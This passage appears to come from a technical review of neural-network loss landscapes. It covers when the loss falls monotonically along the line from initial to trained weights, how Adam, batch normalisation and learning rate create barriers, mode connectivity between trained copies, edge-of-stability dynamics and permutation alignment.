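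The evidence for this account is only correlational, and high learning rates and Adam affect much else besides the biases. Interpolating the biases homogeneously in one of the networks with a barrier would test the account directly. If wide biases are the cause, the barrier should shrink or disappear.

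## When does the line from initialisation meet a barrier?

The loss usually falls or stays level along the line from random weights to trained ones, but some ways of training make barriers common. In 2021 Lucas and colleagues identified three: high learning rates, adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and batch normalisation. They linked all three to the distance between the initial and trained weights, and suggested that networks whose weights move far are more likely to have a barrier. Vlaar and Frankle found a counterexample, and it now seems more likely that distance accompanies barriers than that it causes them.

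### Learning rate, optimiser and batch normalisation

Lucas and colleagues trained fully connected networks of varying depth, width and activation function on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained small convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets. They also trained a language model and autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. They recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics at every point on the line, so stale statistics can't explain the barriers they found.

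The baseline optimiser was SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. Adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient before each step. Adam, the most widely used, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. A weight with tiny but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

The clearest counts come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The table shows how many of these networks had any rise in training loss along the line. It includes only networks that reached a training loss below 0.1, and the counts were calculated from the published percentages.

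| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm | SGD, no batch norm | Adam, batch norm | Adam, no batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 0.003 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 | 15 of 22 | 4 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 20 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| 0.03 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 20 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 24 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 16 | None trained |
| 0.3 | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | None trained |
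| 1.0 | 20 of 24 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | None trained |
| 3.0 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | None trained | None trained |

Lucas and colleagues report that 71% of the networks trained using SGD with a learning rate of 1.0 violated MLI. These were 20 of the 24 networks with batch normalisation and none of the four without it. Across all the networks in their table, 139 of 310 with batch normalisation had a barrier, compared with 8 of 144 without it. High learning rates and Adam caused barriers mostly in networks with batch normalisation.

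The comparison is not entirely fair, because batch normalisation also lets networks train at learning rates that would otherwise fail. No Adam network without it reached the loss threshold at a rate of 0.1 or above, so the table can't show what the line to such a network would look like. But at a rate of 0.01, where Adam networks trained with or without batch normalisation, 20 of the 24 with it had a barrier, compared with none of the 12 without it.

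Most autoencoders trained with SGD kept the MLI property, with a few failures at high learning rates, and Adam produced more failures. Across all the CIFAR models, networks trained with Adam violated MLI 3.2 times as often as those trained with SGD. RMSProp and K-FAC, two other adaptive optimisers, gave results much like Adam's.

### The starting weights of a ResNet

For ResNets, the choice of initialisation matters as much as the optimiser. Lucas and colleagues compared standard initial weights with two alternatives, block-identity initialisation and Fixup. Block-identity initialisation sets the last trainable scale in each residual block to zero, so that the block initially passes its input through. Fixup is a method for training residual networks without normalisation. Lucas and colleagues trained ResNets with 20 to 56 layers and kept those with a training loss below 1.0 on CIFAR-10 or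 2.0 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the share of these networks with a barrier.

| Network | SGD, CIFAR-10 | Adam, CIFAR-10 | SGD, CIFAR-100 | Adam, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch norm, standard start | 54% | 77% | 45% | 62% |
| Batch norm, block-identity start | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| No batch norm, block-identity start | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| No batch norm, Fixup start | 11% | 4% | 28% | 0% |

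Each percentage comes from 15 to 30 networks, so small differences mean little. But the difference between the first two rows is large and appears in all four columns. The networks in the second row also use batch normalisation, so batch normalisation alone doesn't produce these barriers.

The learning rate predicts barriers less well here than on MNIST. Among ResNets trained with SGD and batch normalisation, 38% had a barrier at a learning rate of 0.003, 6% at 0.03 and 35% at 0.3. These percentages combine both kinds of initialisation, which may hide part of the trend.

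### Hard data and a language model

Harder training data did not produce barriers. Lucas and colleagues trained networks on subsets of Fashion-MNIST, from 10 images to the full 60,000. Even when the loss fluctuated during training, it fell smoothly along the line. They then replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, in steps of 2.5 percentage points, until every label was random. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, yet MLI held at every step. They also found that network width and depth had no substantial effect on MLI.

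Their language model was a RoBERTa, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models). They trained it on Esperanto text twice, from different random weights, and the loss fell steadily along the lines from each initialisation to each trained network. Each run lasted a single epoch and took about two hours on a free GPU, so the test shows that a transformer can have the MLI property but is little evidence about models that train for far longer.

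### How much the output turns

To explain when MLI holds, Lucas and colleagues looked at the network's outputs instead of its weights. For a single training example, z(α) denotes the network's logits at the point α. As α runs from 0 to 1, z(α) traces a curve from the untrained output to the trained one. If the logits changed linearly with the weights, the curve would be a straight line, and any convex loss would fall all the way along it to its minimum.

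Real networks bend the curve, and the Gauss length measures by how much. Let v(α) be the curve's velocity, dz/dα, and v̂(α) the same vector scaled to length 1. The Gauss length is

∫₀¹ ‖dv̂/dα‖ dα,

the total angle through which the curve's direction turns, in radians. A straight line has a Gauss length of 0, and half a circle has a Gauss length of π, whatever its size.

Their theorem concerns squared error, L = ‖z − z\*‖², where z\* is the target. If the curve is smooth, starts away from the target, ends exactly on it and has a Gauss length below π/2, the loss falls monotonically. They prove it by contradiction, but there is a shorter direct argument. Because the curve ends at the target, the remaining displacement z\* − z(α) is the sum of all the later velocities, and so

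dL/dα = −2 v(α)·(z\* − z(α)) = −2 ∫_α^1 v(α)·v(s) ds.

If the curve turns by less than a right angle in total, its direction at α makes an acute angle with its direction at every later point s, so all the dot products are positive and the loss must be falling at α. A curve that moves away from the target and still reaches it must therefore turn by at least a right angle in total.

The two-weight network y = w₁w₂x shows how this can happen. Start at (3, 0.1), where the output for x = 1 is 0.3, and end at (0.5, 2), where it is 1, the target. Along the line the output is

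0.3 + 5.45α − 4.75α².

The output reaches 1 when α is about 0.15, rises to 1.86, then falls back to 1. The loss starts at 0.49, drops to zero, climbs to 0.75 at α = 0.57 and drops to zero again. With a single output, the curve can only go forwards or backwards, so this reversal is a turn of π. On the earlier line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the output only rises, so the Gauss length is 0 and the theorem guarantees that the loss falls steadily.

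The same example suggests why distance might matter. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the output at α is

w₁w₂ + α(w₁d₂ + w₂d₁) + α²d₁d₂.

Doubling both changes, d₁ and d₂, doubles the linear term but quadruples the term that bends the curve. Deeper networks also have terms with higher powers. The direction of the changes also matters, since d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs on the line with the barrier and the same sign on the line without one.

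Lucas and colleagues worked out the general version for two-layer linear networks, where the velocity is a linear function of α. The curve therefore never turns by more than π, and the theorem applies if the first and last velocities form an acute angle. They proved that the angle is acute with probability 1 when the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the first layer starts as the transpose of the second, and the learning rate is small enough.

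The theorem's assumptions don't match most of the experiments. The classifiers would normally use cross-entropy, which has no finite target for the logits. The measured loss is also an average over the whole training set, so it can fall even if the loss on some examples rises. A long Gauss length doesn't imply a barrier, because a curve that spirals in towards its target can turn any number of times and still keep getting closer. The average Gauss length was still a good indicator of which networks had barriers, even when it was well above π/2.

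### Networks that barely move

MLI is easiest to prove in lazy training, where the weights hardly change. Over a short enough distance, the logits are almost linear in the weights. Lucas and colleagues used this to prove that a sufficiently wide, fully connected network trained on squared error with a suitably small learning rate has the MLI property with high probability. Their proof relies on an earlier result that the weights of such a network move at most a constant divided by √m, where m is the width of the hidden layers.

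*Edit at your own risk* (2023), a study of networks modified after training, points out a related case that needs no limit on distance. MLI holds if training changes only the last layer and the loss is convex in the logits, as cross-entropy is, because the logits are then exactly linear in the weights that change. Strictly, training must also not overshoot the lowest point on the line.

Neither result covers an ordinary network in which every layer learns, but together they show why the distance between initial and trained weights matters less than it might seem. A last layer can move any distance without creating a barrier, because the logits are linear in its weights.

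### Does distance cause barriers?

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks whose weights moved only a short distance from initialisation consistently had the MLI property, while those whose weights moved further were more likely to violate it. High learning rates, adaptive optimisers and batch normalisation tended to increase the distance. Lucas and colleagues also found that the average Gauss length grew roughly as a power of the distance, with an R² of 0.616 for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers and 0.705 for the autoencoders. They concede that there was no clear power law for the ResNets, where R² was only about 0.40 on both CIFAR datasets.

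Correlations like these could arise even if distance had no effect, so their experiments with optimisers are more useful. They trained a network with two hidden layers, tanh units and no batch normalisation on MNIST for 200 epochs. Some runs used SGD throughout, and others switched to Adam partway through.

| Training | Distance moved | Gauss length | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD at 0.001 | 8.1 | 0.53 | No |
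| SGD at 0.03 | 14.2 | 1.14 | No |
| SGD at 0.1 | 108.5 | 2.91 | No |
| SGD at 0.001, then Adam from epoch 50 | 303.9 | 6.90 | Yes |
| SGD at 0.1, then Adam from epoch 50 | 326.4 | 6.86 | Yes |

The third row has no barrier, even though its Gauss length is almost twice the theorem's limit. Every run that switched to Adam had a barrier, whether the switch came after 2, 10 or 50 epochs.

Lucas and colleagues then separated the length of Adam's steps from their direction. When they combined Adam's directions with SGD's step lengths, the distances stayed below 17 and every line was monotonic. When they combined SGD's directions with Adam's step lengths, the average distance was 382 and every line had a barrier. The barriers were therefore caused by the length of Adam's steps, not their direction.

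As a rough estimate, if Adam moved each of this network's approximately 1.9 million weights by its learning rate of 0.001, the step would have a length of 0.001 × √1,900,000, or about 1.4. Ten such steps in one direction would move the weights as far as SGD did in 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.03. SGD's steps also shrink as the gradient does, whereas Adam's rescaling largely cancels that effect.

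In the earlier table, none of the 24 networks trained without batch normalisation and with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 had a barrier, but here every network that finished training with Adam at that rate had one, even though the architecture is the same. A different batch size, which would change the number of steps, or a different tolerance for tiny rises might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, it isn't safe to conclude from the earlier table that Adam needs batch normalisation to produce barriers.

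The step-length experiment is good evidence that long steps cause barriers, but it can't show that they do so by moving the weights farther from initialisation. Longer steps also change which solution a network reaches and how large its weights become. Isolating the effect of distance would require changing it without changing the trained network's behaviour.

### Moving far without changing

Batch normalisation makes that possible, at least on paper. A normalised layer cancels the scale of the weights that feed it, so the loss doesn't change along the direction of those weights, and the gradient g is at right angles to the weights w. By Pythagoras's theorem, a plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

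‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Every step increases the norm of the weights, and a high learning rate makes it grow faster. Without weight decay to shrink them, the weights can end up far from the initialisation, partly through growth that doesn't affect the output. This may be why Lucas and colleagues found a wider spread of distances among networks with batch normalisation, with more of them ending far from the initialisation.

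Now suppose every layer is normalised and every trained weight is multiplied by the same factor c. The points on the new line are (1 − α)θ_0 + αcθ_T. Apart from their overall scale, which has no effect, these are the points of the original line at

β = αc / (1 − α + αc).

With c = 10, the halfway point of the original line moves to α = 0.09. The distance between the two ends grows roughly tenfold, but the line passes through the same functions in the same order, so any barrier keeps its height and moves closer to the start. The Gauss length stays the same because it depends on the shape of the output curve, not on how quickly α moves along it.

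Real networks only approximate this, because their output layers usually have no normalisation after them, the trainable scales and shifts in the normalisation layers affect the output, and different layers grow by different factors. Still, the calculation shows that distance alone can't create a barrier in a normalised network.

An experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggests the same. The line from a ResNet-20's standard initial weights to its trained weights had a barrier, but lines to the same trained weights from new block-identity initialisations did not. In a standard ResNet-20, block-identity initialisation sets only 336 scales to zero, out of about 270,000 weights, so it should change the distance between initial and trained weights far less than it changes the loss curve along the line.

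A likely reason is that these scales control how much each residual block contributes. Under block-identity initialisation they grow from zero along the line, so blocks whose weights are still mostly random add little to the signal. Under standard initialisation they start at 1, so the same blocks contribute at close to full strength.

### The ResNet-18 sweeps

Vlaar and Frankle tested the distance hypothesis on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. In one set of runs they held the learning rate fixed throughout training, and they report these distances:

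| Fixed learning rate | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 |

These distances are presumably relative to the length of the initial weight vector, since otherwise a network with millions of weights would have hardly moved. In their appendix, Vlaar and Frankle describe the line for a learning rate of 0.01 as non-monotonic, although the network trained at 0.1 had travelled further. They answer "No!!" to the distance hypothesis in the slides for their conference talk.

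The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the crucial curve. The main text calls it a barrier, consistent with the appendix, but a summary table calls it a plateau. The counterexample depends on there being a barrier at 0.01. A long plateau with a small rise would fit all three descriptions.

Even with a barrier, the result rules out only the strict claim that a network that moves further is always more likely to have one. A general tendency could still hold, because the two distances differ by just 17%, whereas those of the MNIST networks with and without barriers differed by a factor of three or more.

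In their weight-decay runs, barriers appeared only without weight decay and only for some random seeds. This result is harder to relate to distance. Lucas and colleagues had found no significant effect of regularisation, which includes weight decay, but a survey with few runs per setting could easily miss an effect that appears only for some seeds.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their initial values, so it doesn't remove barriers by keeping the network close to its start. A network whose weights shrank to zero would have a relative distance of exactly 1. If the trained weights were at right angles to the initial ones and a quarter as long, the distance would be √(1 + 0.25²), or 1.03, the same as in the first row of the table. A network trained without weight decay could reach the same distance if its weights grew. The loss along the lines to these two networks could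 look very different, but the distance alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The proofs and the MNIST experiments both support the safer half of the hypothesis, that networks that move very little should have no barrier. The other half is less well supported. A long distance is a warning sign when the architecture, initialisation and weight decay stay the same, as in the step-length experiment, but distance is a poor way to compare networks that differ in any of these. The Gauss length is a better candidate for an explanation because uniform growth of normalised weights doesn't affect it, but no published work has tested whether it predicts the barriers in the ResNet-18s.

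### Transformers and newer optimisers

Recent work offers only partial tests. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, the 60 monotonic lines came from networks trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and 40 of those networks started from weights two or five times the usual size. So Adam doesn't always break MLI. But these were small tanh networks without batch normalisation, a setting in which the MNIST survey also found no barriers at that rate. On the harder elastic-disc problem, both exceptions came from networks trained on the squared error of the differential equation, not from those trained to minimise the disc's energy.

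The published lines for large transformers start from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base language models with versions that received further training to make them more useful. The loss changed monotonically along the lines between them for two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The base models had a lower loss, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The two ends of each line were close together in weight space, so these lines resemble lazy training more than a full run from random weights.

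The same study also looked at models whose developers had continued pre-training on more text. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats from the further-trained model to the base, which is a large overall fall in the direction of training. This fall is compatible with MLI, but the total change can't rule out a smaller rise along the way.

Muon, a newer optimiser, would be a good test of the step-length explanation. It makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction, so the size of the gradient has little effect on the length of the step, as with Adam. If long steps cause barriers, Muon should produce them too. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares networks trained with Muon and with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, but it connects trained networks to one another, along paths with a bend in the middle. No one seems to have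 published results for the straight line from random weights to a network trained with Muon, or to a transformer after a full-length training run.

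## When does training settle into one basin?

Interpolating between a network's initial and trained weights involves only one training outcome, so it can't show whether training might have ended in a different basin, or region of low loss. A more direct test is to train a network partway, copy it, finish training the two copies separately, and interpolate between the results. If no barrier of higher loss separates them, the network had already settled into a basin when it was copied.

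### Training two copies

Frankle and colleagues ran this test in their 2020 work on linear mode connectivity. They trained a network for k iterations, copied it, and trained the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the training images. They called the network stable from iteration k if the line between the trained copies had no error barrier by their 2% criterion. Each result averages nine runs, from three initialisations and three data orders.

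When they made the copies at the initialisation, only a small MNIST network was stable. For the other four networks, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started from identical weights. The initial weights alone therefore don't determine the basin. All four networks became stable later:

| Network | Stable from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
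|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Iteration 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Iteration 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

These times are based on test error. On training data, the CIFAR-10 times were the same, but ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any iteration tested, so the ImageNet times are less certain.

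Copies made later also have less time left to drift apart, which could make a network look stable. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of the CIFAR-10 networks for the length of a full run, no matter when they had made it. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Stable copies end up far apart. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. Two copies trained from that point ended up separated by more than half the distance between the initial and trained weights. The basin is therefore wide, and SGD still moves the weights a long way within it.

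Stale batch-normalisation statistics may exaggerate the barriers between unstable copies, as they did between the ResNet-50s that Jordan and colleagues trained separately. Frankle and colleagues do not mention recomputing these statistics. Doing so might lower the barriers and, in some cases, give an earlier estimate of when training settles into one basin.

They also applied the test to networks with most of their weights removed. On the harder tasks, these sparse networks reached full accuracy only when they started from weights at which they were stable. The sparse ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5, and the full network at epoch 18. Randomly pruned networks never became stable or reached full accuracy, which suggests that stability and accuracy don't simply reflect how far training has progressed.

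### Why copies and checkpoints give different dates

Frankle's lines from a checkpoint to its own final weights give a different set of dates:

| Network | No barrier between copies from | No barrier from checkpoint to end after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Iteration 2,000 (3%) | Iteration 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 | Iteration 1,000 (1.6%) | Iteration 8,000 (13%) |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 40 (44%) |

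Part of the gap may arise because the copy test allows a 2-point rise in error, while the checkpoint dates are based on any visible rise in loss. The checkpoint dates are also less reliable, because Tao and colleagues found no error barriers on such lines after recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics.

The larger reason is that the tests measure different things. Training copies of the network tests whether the remaining randomness can still change the region where training ends, while interpolating from a checkpoint tests whether the loss rises on the straight line to one particular endpoint. In Wang and colleagues' circular trough, two copies released on the same side both slide round to the single minimum, so no barrier separates them, but the straight line from their starting point to that minimum crosses the hill.

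The opposite case can occur with a single weight x. Suppose the loss is (x² − 1)², which has minima at x = −1 and x = 1, and training starts at x = 0. The loss falls from 1 to 0 along the line to either minimum, but a tiny nudge decides which one training reaches, and the line between the two minima has a barrier of height 1. VGG-16 is in a similar position at initialisation. The loss hardly rises along the line to its trained weights, yet two copies trained from the same initialisation end up with a barrier between them.

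Between iterations 1,000 and 8,000, VGG-16 seems to have settled into one basin even though the straight line from its current weights to its final weights still crossed a loss barrier. The two tests agree for ResNet-20 but disagree for the other two networks, so the agreement is not good evidence that they detect the same event.

### The tangent kernel

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the copy test while tracking another property of the network, its tangent kernel. For a network with one output f(x), the tangent kernel of two inputs x and x′ is

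κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. The kernel κ(x, x′) describes how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If it is zero, a small step on x′ leaves the output for x unchanged. In the two-weight network y = w₁w₂x, the gradient at x = 1 is (w₂, w₁), so κ(1, 1) = w₁² + w₂². This grows from 0.02 at (w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 0.1) to 2 at (1, 1).

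The kernel hardly changes in lazy training, but Fort and colleagues found that in ordinary networks it changes quickly at first. They trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the kernel at moments 0.4 epochs apart, ignoring changes in its overall size. The kernel's rate of change fell steeply over the first few epochs, then levelled off at a low value. The barrier between copies disappeared at about the same time, once the copies were made two to three epochs into training. Frankle and colleagues' figure of 2,000 iterations is about five epochs, which roughly agrees. The pattern also held at a constant learning rate, so learning-rate drops can't explain it.

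Fort and colleagues then measured how useful the kernel was at different times. They stopped ordinary training at a chosen epoch, replaced the network with its linear approximation at those weights, and trained that instead, which keeps the kernel fixed. The kernel from epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the initial kernel's error. Matching a full 200-epoch run required a kernel from between epochs 30 and 90. The network therefore keeps learning useful features long after it has settled on a basin.

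There is a mathematical reason to expect a link between the kernel and the basin. If the outputs were exactly linear in the weights, the kernel would be constant and, with a convex loss, no straight line between two solutions could have a barrier. But the linear approximation was still clearly worse than full training when the barriers disappeared, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. Other things also change quickly in the first epochs, including the gradients and the accuracy, so the shared timing doesn't show that the kernel's slowdown settles the basin.

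### How the learning rate limits curvature

The learning rate also shapes the landscape that a network sees early in training, through a limit that follows from a one-line calculation. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so a gradient step with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The distance from the minimum shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means

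a < 2/η.

This is why the earlier example with a curvature of 100 needed a step size below 0.02. On a quadratic with many dimensions, the most sharply curved direction limits the step size. The curvature in that direction, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

Training on a quadratic loss diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η, because the curvature is the same everywhere. A neural network can escape this divergence because the curvature of its loss changes as its weights move.

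**The catapult effect** occurs when the sharpness starts above 2/η. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a small case, a linear network with one hidden layer of n units, a single training example and a target output of 0. If f is the output, the loss is f²/2. Let λ be the value of the tangent kernel, which at the minimum equals the sharpness. Each gradient step changes them by exact rules:

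f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

If ηλ is between 2 and 4 and f is small, f flips its sign and grows at every step. Because ηλ − 4 is negative, λ falls, slowly at first and then faster as f² grows. Once λ is far enough below 2/η, f shrinks and training converges. Starting from f = 1 and λ = 2.5, with n = 100 and η = 1, the limit is 2 and the rules give:

| Step | Loss | λ |
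|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 7.72 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 8.86 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 5.32 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 1.27 |

The loss rises almost eighteenfold, and the network ends in a region about half as sharply curved as where it started. In this model, training diverges if the learning rate η exceeds 4 divided by the initial λ. For real networks with ReLU units, Lewkowycz and colleagues found a limit of about 12 divided by the initial λ. They expect the effect to end within about 100 steps.

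**The break-even point** concerns networks that start below the limit. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, assumed that sharpness rises early in training until SGD is no longer stable along the most curved direction. They named the moment when this first happens the break-even point. Noise brings it forward. If the curvature in that direction varies between examples with standard deviation s, and each batch has S examples from a much larger dataset, SGD is stable while

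(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/S ≤ 1,

where λ now stands for the sharpness. With full batches the noise term vanishes and the limit is 2/η again. If s is ten times λ and S is 100, the limit is half as high, at 1/η. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch therefore keeps SGD in less sharply curved regions. In their experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training at a rate of 0.001 did reach higher curvature than training at 0.01.

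**The edge of stability** comes next. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on full batches and found that sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. With vanishingly small steps, the sharpness of a VGG on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so keeping it below 2/η throughout training would require a learning rate of less than about 0.0009. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to grow.

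Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that when SGD uses small batches, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss settles lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) supports this prediction at three batch sizes, although its figures for batches of 100 fit less well. There, 2/η is 200, the batch measure is about 183, and the full-loss sharpness is about 200.

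Most of this early evidence came from small image classifiers. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since looked for the edge of stability in language models with up to 787 million weights. They found it at most checkpoints, but not when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batches were too small. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a version of sharpness adapted to the Muon optimiser also levels off in models with up to a billion weights.

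### What a straight line can detect

A line from the initial to the trained weights can miss the catapult effect. In the worked example, the loss on that line falls smoothly from 0.50 at the start to 0.09 halfway and almost 0 at the end, although training passed through a loss of 8.86. The effect also ends too early to be what settles training into one basin. It takes about 100 steps, while the CIFAR-10 networks needed 1,000 to 2,000 iterations to become stable.

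Interpolating along a long line is also a poor way to measure sharpness. The curvature of the interpolation curve at any point is a weighted average of the curvatures in all the principal directions, and the sharpest direction may have almost no weight. If the sharpness is 200, the curvature in every other direction is 1, and the cosine between the line and the sharpest direction is 0.01, then the curvature along the line is only 1.02. This curvature is a lower bound on the sharpness, which isn't enough to locate the break-even point.

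Interpolating across a single step works better. If the curvature along a full-batch step is exactly 2/η, the step ends at the same loss on the opposite side of the valley, so the plot shows a symmetrical dip. Xing and colleagues saw such dips when they interpolated across single updates, and Cohen and colleagues cite this finding as an early report of the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano point out that noisy batches make SGD swing back and forth even where the curvature is low, so a dip doesn't prove that training is at the edge of stability. To distinguish the two causes, they raise the learning rate or shrink the batches. At the edge of stability, this throws the weights out of the valley, whereas swings caused only by noise just get wider.

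Curvature can also vary along a line where the loss is flat. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the copy test with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and measured curvature at points between the trained copies. When the copies had separated late, curvature varied more along the line than the loss did.

### Reordering the hidden units

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) finds that linear mode connectivity commonly appears in two settings: between copies of a network that share their early training, and between independently trained networks after the hidden units of one are reordered to match those of the other.

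The order of the units can create a barrier by itself. A network with two ReLU units whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are also 1 and −1 computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes both the incoming and outgoing weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes the same function. Halfway between these two networks, every weight is zero, and so is the output. Undoing the swap removes the barrier because it makes the two networks identical.

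The hidden units in Frankle's MNIST network, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, can be ordered in more than 10^772 equivalent ways, so two separate training runs will almost never end with matching orderings. To align two networks, researchers usually look for the ordering that brings their weights, or the outputs of their hidden units, as close together as possible. Ainsworth and colleagues obtained their barrier-free pairs this way. *BUMP* (2026) also describes these pairs. Jordan and colleagues' ResNets, however, needed REPAIR as well as alignment.

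Transformers also allow weight changes other than reordering that leave the function the same, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds that using them can lower or remove barriers. The simplest such change is the one between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) in the two-weight network, where one layer shrinks as the other grows. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports connected pairs among networks that send each input to a few specialised parts, once the parts of one network are matched to those of the other.

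Reordering a network's hidden units does not change the function it computes, but it normally moves the network to a different basin. If the loss barrier between two networks disappears only after the units of one are reordered, the networks are in different basins in weight space but in the same basin "up to permutation". A barrier between two networks may therefore mean only that their units are in a different order.

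Even without reordering, basins have no sharp boundaries. In the two-weight network, the loss never exceeds 0.016 on the straight lines from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) and to (0.5, 2), but it reaches 0.316 on the line between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). With a tolerance of 0.02, the network at (1, 1) therefore shares a basin with each of the other two, but those two don't share one with each other. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "basin" in another sense, for the neighbourhood in which a language model keeps its abilities when its weights change at random.

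### One changed weight

Copies that separate at initialisation could, in principle, reach the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* with a more controlled version of the copy experiment. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order, and disturbed one copy's weights once, at a chosen time.

At initialisation, a disturbance 0.01% the size of the initial weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier between two trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. By 0.5% through training, the same disturbances produced much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only disturbances as large as 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier.

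Reordering the units did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies learned different functions. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher. The search might have missed a better ordering, but the same method lowers barriers between networks that start from different weights, so its complete failure here is some evidence against this.

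The results also show that when a network settles depends on the size of the disturbance, and on the network and how it is trained. Frankle and colleagues' figure for ResNet-20, 3% of the way through training, applies to one kind of disturbance, a different data order for the rest of training. A longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive to disturbance, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Even the wide network with a long warm-up remained sensitive at initialisation.

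Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier between them grew exponentially. The distance should have done so if small differences grew at a constant relative rate, as in a simple chaotic system. In the image classifiers, copies that ended further apart usually had higher barriers between them, but this relationship was weak or absent in fine-tuned language models.

### Language models

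Copies of a language model made late in pre-training can usually be averaged without hurting performance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training three copies of a 7-billion-weight model from one checkpoint on different orderings of the same data. For each of six data mixes, the average of the three copies matched or beat the best single copy. A severe loss barrier between the copies would have made the average perform much worse. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports a similar result for two branches of a 2-billion-weight model that differed only in how their data was shuffled. Averages of checkpoints within each branch scored 49.49 and 49.55 on a set of benchmarks, and two averages across both branches scored 49.64 and 50.07.

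These copies separated long after the early phase. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, intervened much earlier. They trained pairs of identical GPT-2 models with 124 million weights, but at step 200 of 9,536 they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in one model's batch. By the end of training, the two models were 44.1% as far apart as models trained from different random seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 3.0% as high.

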